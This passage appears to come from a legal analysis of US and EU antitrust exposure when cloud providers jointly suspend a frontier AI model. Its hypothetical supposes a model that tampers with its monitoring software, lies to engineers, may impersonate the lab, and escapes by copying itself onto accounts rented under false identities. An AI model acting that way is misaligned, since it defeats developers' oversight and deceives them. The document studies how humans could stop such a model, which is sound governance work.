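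A provider that relied on section 708 of the Defense Production Act or on the July bill would lose on the same ground, because both permit companies to cooperate without requiring it. A provider under a binding US order to switch off the machines would have a better argument, because it would have had no choice. It is uncertain whether a European court would accept that an American order excused a shutdown in Dublin.

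European officials might also object to the order itself. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

A suspended lab could not recover treble damages in Europe, where courts award only the actual loss and interest. Fines could be much larger than in the United States. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) gives the British maximum as 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the EU has the same limit. A provider with a turnover of $500 billion could in theory face a fine of $50 billion in Britain and another of the same size in the EU.

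Providers could avoid much of this risk by leaving their European machines on, but the lab could then move the model there. To stop the model everywhere, they would need separate legal cover in each jurisdiction. Britain and the EU have signed an agreement to cooperate on competition cases, according to the European Commission. This may help their officials share information in an emergency, but neither side can approve a suspension on the other's behalf.

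## One joint suspension under six legal designs

If five providers switched off the same AI model on the same evening, whether they broke US antitrust law would depend on how each came to do so. A hypothetical case illustrates the differences.

In this hypothetical case, a frontier lab rents all its computing power from five competing providers. Alder supplies 40 percent, Birch 30, Cedar 15, Dogwood 10 and Elm 5. Alder and Birch also sell their own AI models, while the other three only rent out chips. A security researcher publishes logs suggesting that the lab's newest model is working against its developer. The model appears to have changed the software that monitors it and then lied to the lab's engineers about the change. Copies of the model run on all five clouds.

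| Providers that have stopped | Still running if the largest stop first | Still running if the smallest stop first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 95% |
| Two | 30% | 85% |
| Three | 15% | 70% |
| Four | 5% | 40% |
| Five | 0% | 0% |

Even 5 percent would probably be enough to keep the model running. A lab that had only Elm left would have to turn away most of its customers, but it could give the remaining machines to whichever model it liked. Elm might also have spare chips to rent out. A complete halt therefore requires all five providers to take part.

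The table below compares six ways of getting them to stop. The times are rough guesses.

| Design | Do the providers agree with each other? | Likely antitrust test | Who could sue | Time to stop all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider decides alone on published evidence | No | None under Section 1; Section 2 if a provider has monopoly power | The lab, mainly for breach of contract | Days, if all five act |
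| The lab asks, or its contracts contain a trigger | No, if each contract stands alone | Rule of reason | The lab, if it disputes the trigger; its users, with a weak claim | Minutes to hours |
| Each provider contracts to follow an evaluator | Open to dispute | Rule of reason, or per se if a court finds a boycott | The lab, its users, governments | Hours after the evaluator's finding |
| The providers agree expressly | Yes | Per se or rule of reason | The lab, its users, governments | Hours |
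| They agree under a statute or approved plan | Yes | A statutory defence, if they meet its conditions | The lab, which must defeat the defence | Hours with a plan ready, otherwise months |
| A government orders the halt | No | None for what the order requires | The lab, mainly against the government | Hours after the order |

### Each provider decides alone

Each provider reads the logs, checks its own systems and decides for itself whether to suspend the model. If all five suspend it, that is parallel conduct, and under *Twombly* the lab would need to allege further facts to bring a conspiracy claim.

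The five providers may reach different answers. Alder might suspend the model on Wednesday while Birch's lawyers ask for another day and Elm's engineers conclude from the logs that the problem is an ordinary bug. The lab could then spend Wednesday moving the model to Elm.

The researcher's post could also create a legal problem if it urges all five providers to switch off the model at six o'clock on Thursday and they do. The lab would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), under which competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation that they know calls for joint action. A provider that reads the evidence and acts on it has not accepted such an invitation. Executives should also be careful about replying in public, because the *Buist* complaint consists largely of such replies, according to Stan.

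The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also failed to call the senior people who had made the decisions as witnesses at trial, and the Court treated this as strong evidence against them. Birch should therefore expect the person who decided to suspend the model to testify about why.

### The lab asks its suppliers to stop

The legal risk is lowest if the lab makes the decision, because a customer can turn off its own machines. If the lab's engineers believe the logs, they can tell all five providers to shut the model down that night. Each provider then follows a customer's instruction, so none has refused to deal with the lab. The providers would still need to check that this instruction, and any later one to restart, came from the lab, because a model that lies to its engineers might also try to send messages in their name.

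If the lab worries that it would hesitate to suspend its model, it could write a trigger into its contracts with the providers in advance. For example, each contract could require the provider to suspend the model if a named auditor reported that the model had disabled its monitoring, even if the lab objected by then. These contracts are agreements between a buyer and a seller, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

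The risk rises if the providers start to care whether each other's contracts include the trigger. Alder might refuse to accept the trigger until Birch has accepted it, or all five might make it a condition of supplying any lab. The lab could then have a claim even though it signed the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981) cites an earlier case, *Perma Life Mufflers*, in which businesses that had sought a franchise could still sue over its terms.

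### Each provider follows an independent evaluator

Suppose each provider promises in a contract with an outside evaluator to suspend any model that the evaluator finds is working against its developer. No provider has promised anything to another, but all five will suspend the model when the evaluator tells them to.

Lawyers would compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the evaluator as the hub and its contracts with the providers as the spokes. Such contracts can be lawful by themselves, but they become part of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competing providers.

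*Interstate Circuit* is the classic example, with a cinema manager at the hub and film distributors around the rim. A more recent one is *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, which the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court decided in 2000. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States, at an average of 30 percent above cost, while warehouse clubs such as Costco added only about 9 percent. In 1992 Toys "R" Us met manufacturers one by one and told them it did not want the clubs to sell the same toys. About ten manufacturers agreed to sell the clubs only special items or combination packs, whose prices shoppers could not easily compare.

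The clubs were a fast-growing outlet, and no manufacturer wanted to give them up while its rivals kept selling there. Toys "R" Us therefore passed messages between the manufacturers, to the effect of "I'll stop if they stop", and handled complaints when one of them appeared to break the agreement. Regular toys fell from more than 90 percent of the clubs' purchases from Mattel in 1989 to zero by 1993. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had joined a per se illegal boycott.

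The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the evidence for a rim. In his partial dissent in *Toys "R" Us, Inc*, Commissioner Orson Swindle found clear evidence of the separate deals but very little evidence that the manufacturers had devised a boycott among themselves. The court acknowledged that some evidence supported the company's account, but it only had to decide whether the FTC's conclusion was reasonable.

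The evaluator's contracts could lead to the same argument. If Alder promises to follow the evaluator and Birch does not, a lab that wants no interference can move to Birch. The suspended lab would argue that Alder must have signed because it knew Birch would sign too. A clause bringing the contracts into force only when all five had signed would be strong evidence of this, as would messages in which the evaluator told Birch what Alder planned to do.

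The providers could fairly answer that an evaluator that sells neither models nor computing power gains nothing from removing a lab, whereas Toys "R" Us wanted to get rid of cheaper competitors. Their defense would also be stronger if Alder had signed first, followed the evaluator from that day and kept the right to leave. But in *Silver*, the members' separate promises to obey the Exchange still counted as collective action. It would be safer for the evaluator to publish its findings and let each provider decide how to respond, although Elm might then do nothing.

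### The providers agree among themselves

If the five providers agreed on a call on Tuesday night to suspend the model at six the next morning, the lab would have little trouble proving an agreement. In *Binderup v. Pathe Exchange* (1923), a film exhibitor made a similar accusation, saying that the companies controlling film distribution had combined to cancel his contracts and refuse him new ones. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a combination would violate the Sherman Act.

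Each provider that joins makes the suspension more effective but harder to defend legally. If only Alder and Birch agree, 30 percent of the machines keep running, and the two providers can point out that the lab still has suppliers. If all five agree, the lab has no supplier left. But a partial boycott can still be illegal, as in the toy case, where the manufacturers accounted for only about 40 percent of the market for traditional toys.

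Including Alder and Birch makes a per se ruling more likely, because both compete with the lab. As a compromise, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm could agree with each other while Alder and Birch decide separately. Those three have no models to sell, so their motive would be easier to defend. But the three supply only 30 percent of the lab's computing power, and the model would keep running unless Alder and Birch each chose to stop it.

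### Permission or an order from the government

To use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the five providers would need an approved plan in place before Tuesday. The plan would also have to cover a model that has deceived its developer but has not attacked anyone.

The July 2026 bill fits these facts better because it covers AI that could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor it, but Congress has not passed the bill.

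Neither the Act nor the bill would make Elm take part, but a binding order would. The providers would also not have to negotiate with each other. An official would first need legal authority for the order, perhaps under section 101 of the Act. The lab could ask a judge to block the order, but providers that had already obeyed it would keep their protection under section 707.

### What a wrongful week could cost

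Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how much money could be at stake. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If its providers wrongfully shut it down for a week, it would lose at most about $630 million of revenue during that week, or $1.9 billion after trebling. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, the most it would lose in a week rises to $1.3 billion, or $3.9 billion after trebling.

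Courts award lost profit, which is less than lost revenue because a company saves some costs when it is not serving customers. The company's overall profitability matters much less. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo. A shutdown would have cost it money in either quarter.

Anthropic's lost profit would depend heavily on who paid for the idle machines. Zinner reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If the providers charged nothing during the suspension and Anthropic saved that whole cost, its lost profit for the week would be at most about $284 million, or roughly $850 million after trebling. If Anthropic still had to pay for the machines, its lost profit could be close to the full $630 million in revenue.

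The losses might also continue after the shutdown ended. If 2 percent of Anthropic's business moved to a rival for a year, the company would lose about $660 million in revenue, more than the revenue from the week of the shutdown.

Under joint and several liability, every provider that joined an illegal agreement would be liable for all of this. In *Texas Industries*, a construction company accused several New Orleans concrete makers of fixing prices but sued only one of them. The concrete maker it sued sought contribution from three others, meaning it wanted them to pay part of any damages. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal antitrust law gives a defendant no right to contribution, and it left any change to Congress.

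If liability were divided by the computing power each company supplies, Elm's share of a $1.9 billion judgment would be $95 million. But the lab could sue Elm alone and collect the whole amount, and Elm could not make Alder reimburse it. If Alder settled early for $100 million, Elm could still owe $1.8 billion, because courts generally treble the loss before they subtract a settlement. Opponents of contribution told the Court that this threat of "Russian roulette" helps deter conspiracies. The same threat might also deter Elm from joining a justified suspension, leaving the model running on Elm's machines.

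### If the model has escaped and rented its own machines

Now suppose that the lab's own accounts are in order, but copies of its model have escaped and rented machines from all five providers under false identities. AI agents have already shown some of the necessary skills. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that the models that attacked Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials. In *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, Constantin (2026) described an agent that faked identities to plant malicious software.

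The antitrust risk is much lower when the providers jointly close fake accounts, because this does not exclude a lawful competitor. The lab can still sell its model, and its customers can still use it. The holder of a fake account is not a business that can sue for lost profits. The providers are also fighting fraud, as the cement makers were in *Cement Manufacturers*.

This changes the result under all six designs. A provider acting alone has an obvious reason to close an account opened under a false name, whatever its competitors do. The lab would probably want the copies gone and could help the providers recognise them, though it could not give orders about accounts it does not own. An evaluator could send all five providers the same warning signs without asking for any promise. Even an express agreement would probably fall under the rule of reason, and the providers would have a good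 defence. They would have little need for an approved plan. A government order would mainly be useful if Elm ignored the warnings and left the copies running.

The main danger is that the providers might mistakenly close the accounts of a real start-up that had filled in its forms badly. If the start-up proved that they had illegally agreed to exclude it and that it had lost $200,000, it could recover three times that amount, $600,000. Its case would be stronger if it competed with Alder and the five had treated a shared list as final. In *United States v. First National Pictures* (1930), the US Supreme Court held that film distributors had acted unlawfully by using shared credit committees to exclude certain cinema buyers. Each provider should therefore use a list of suspicious accounts only as a reason to check its own records. If an intruder has taken over a real customer's account, the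 provider should remove the intruder and give the account back.

### Features that lower the risk

Some precautions would help the providers under any of the six designs:

- The suspension covers only the model in the logs, and the lab's other work continues.
- Each provider writes down its evidence before it acts. If it is deciding alone, it also explains why it would suspend the model even if no competitor did.
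- The lab receives notice and reasons as soon as this is safe, and somebody independent of the providers reviews its reply within days.
- The providers share only technical information about the danger. They do not discuss prices, spare capacity or other customers, and employees who sell rival models do not see what they share.
- The suspension ends on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies another one.
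- The lab knows from the start what it must do to get the model running again, and each provider checks for itself whether the lab has done it.

A short and narrow suspension also costs less if the providers are wrong. Based on Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, three days offline would cost at most $270 million, or $810 million after trebling. If the suspended model brought in only a fifth of the revenue, the trebled figure would fall to $162 million.

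The limits on sharing information are partly about evidence. After the toy boycott, the FTC ordered Toys "R" Us to stop passing suppliers' plans and complaints to other suppliers, and barred it for five years from dropping a supplier for selling to the warehouse clubs. The company worried that it could not prove its ordinary buying decisions were innocent, but the Seventh Circuit thought adequate internal safeguards should let it do so. Alder could likewise record who took part in its decision to suspend the lab.

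Some of these precautions conflict with speed or secrecy. If the providers warned the lab on Tuesday night, the model might read the message and copy itself elsewhere before they acted. They could instead give notice at the moment of suspension and hold the review afterwards. A fixed end date could also arrive while the model was still dangerous. Each provider could then examine the new evidence and decide alone whether to continue the suspension, even if a plan or an order had covered the original one.
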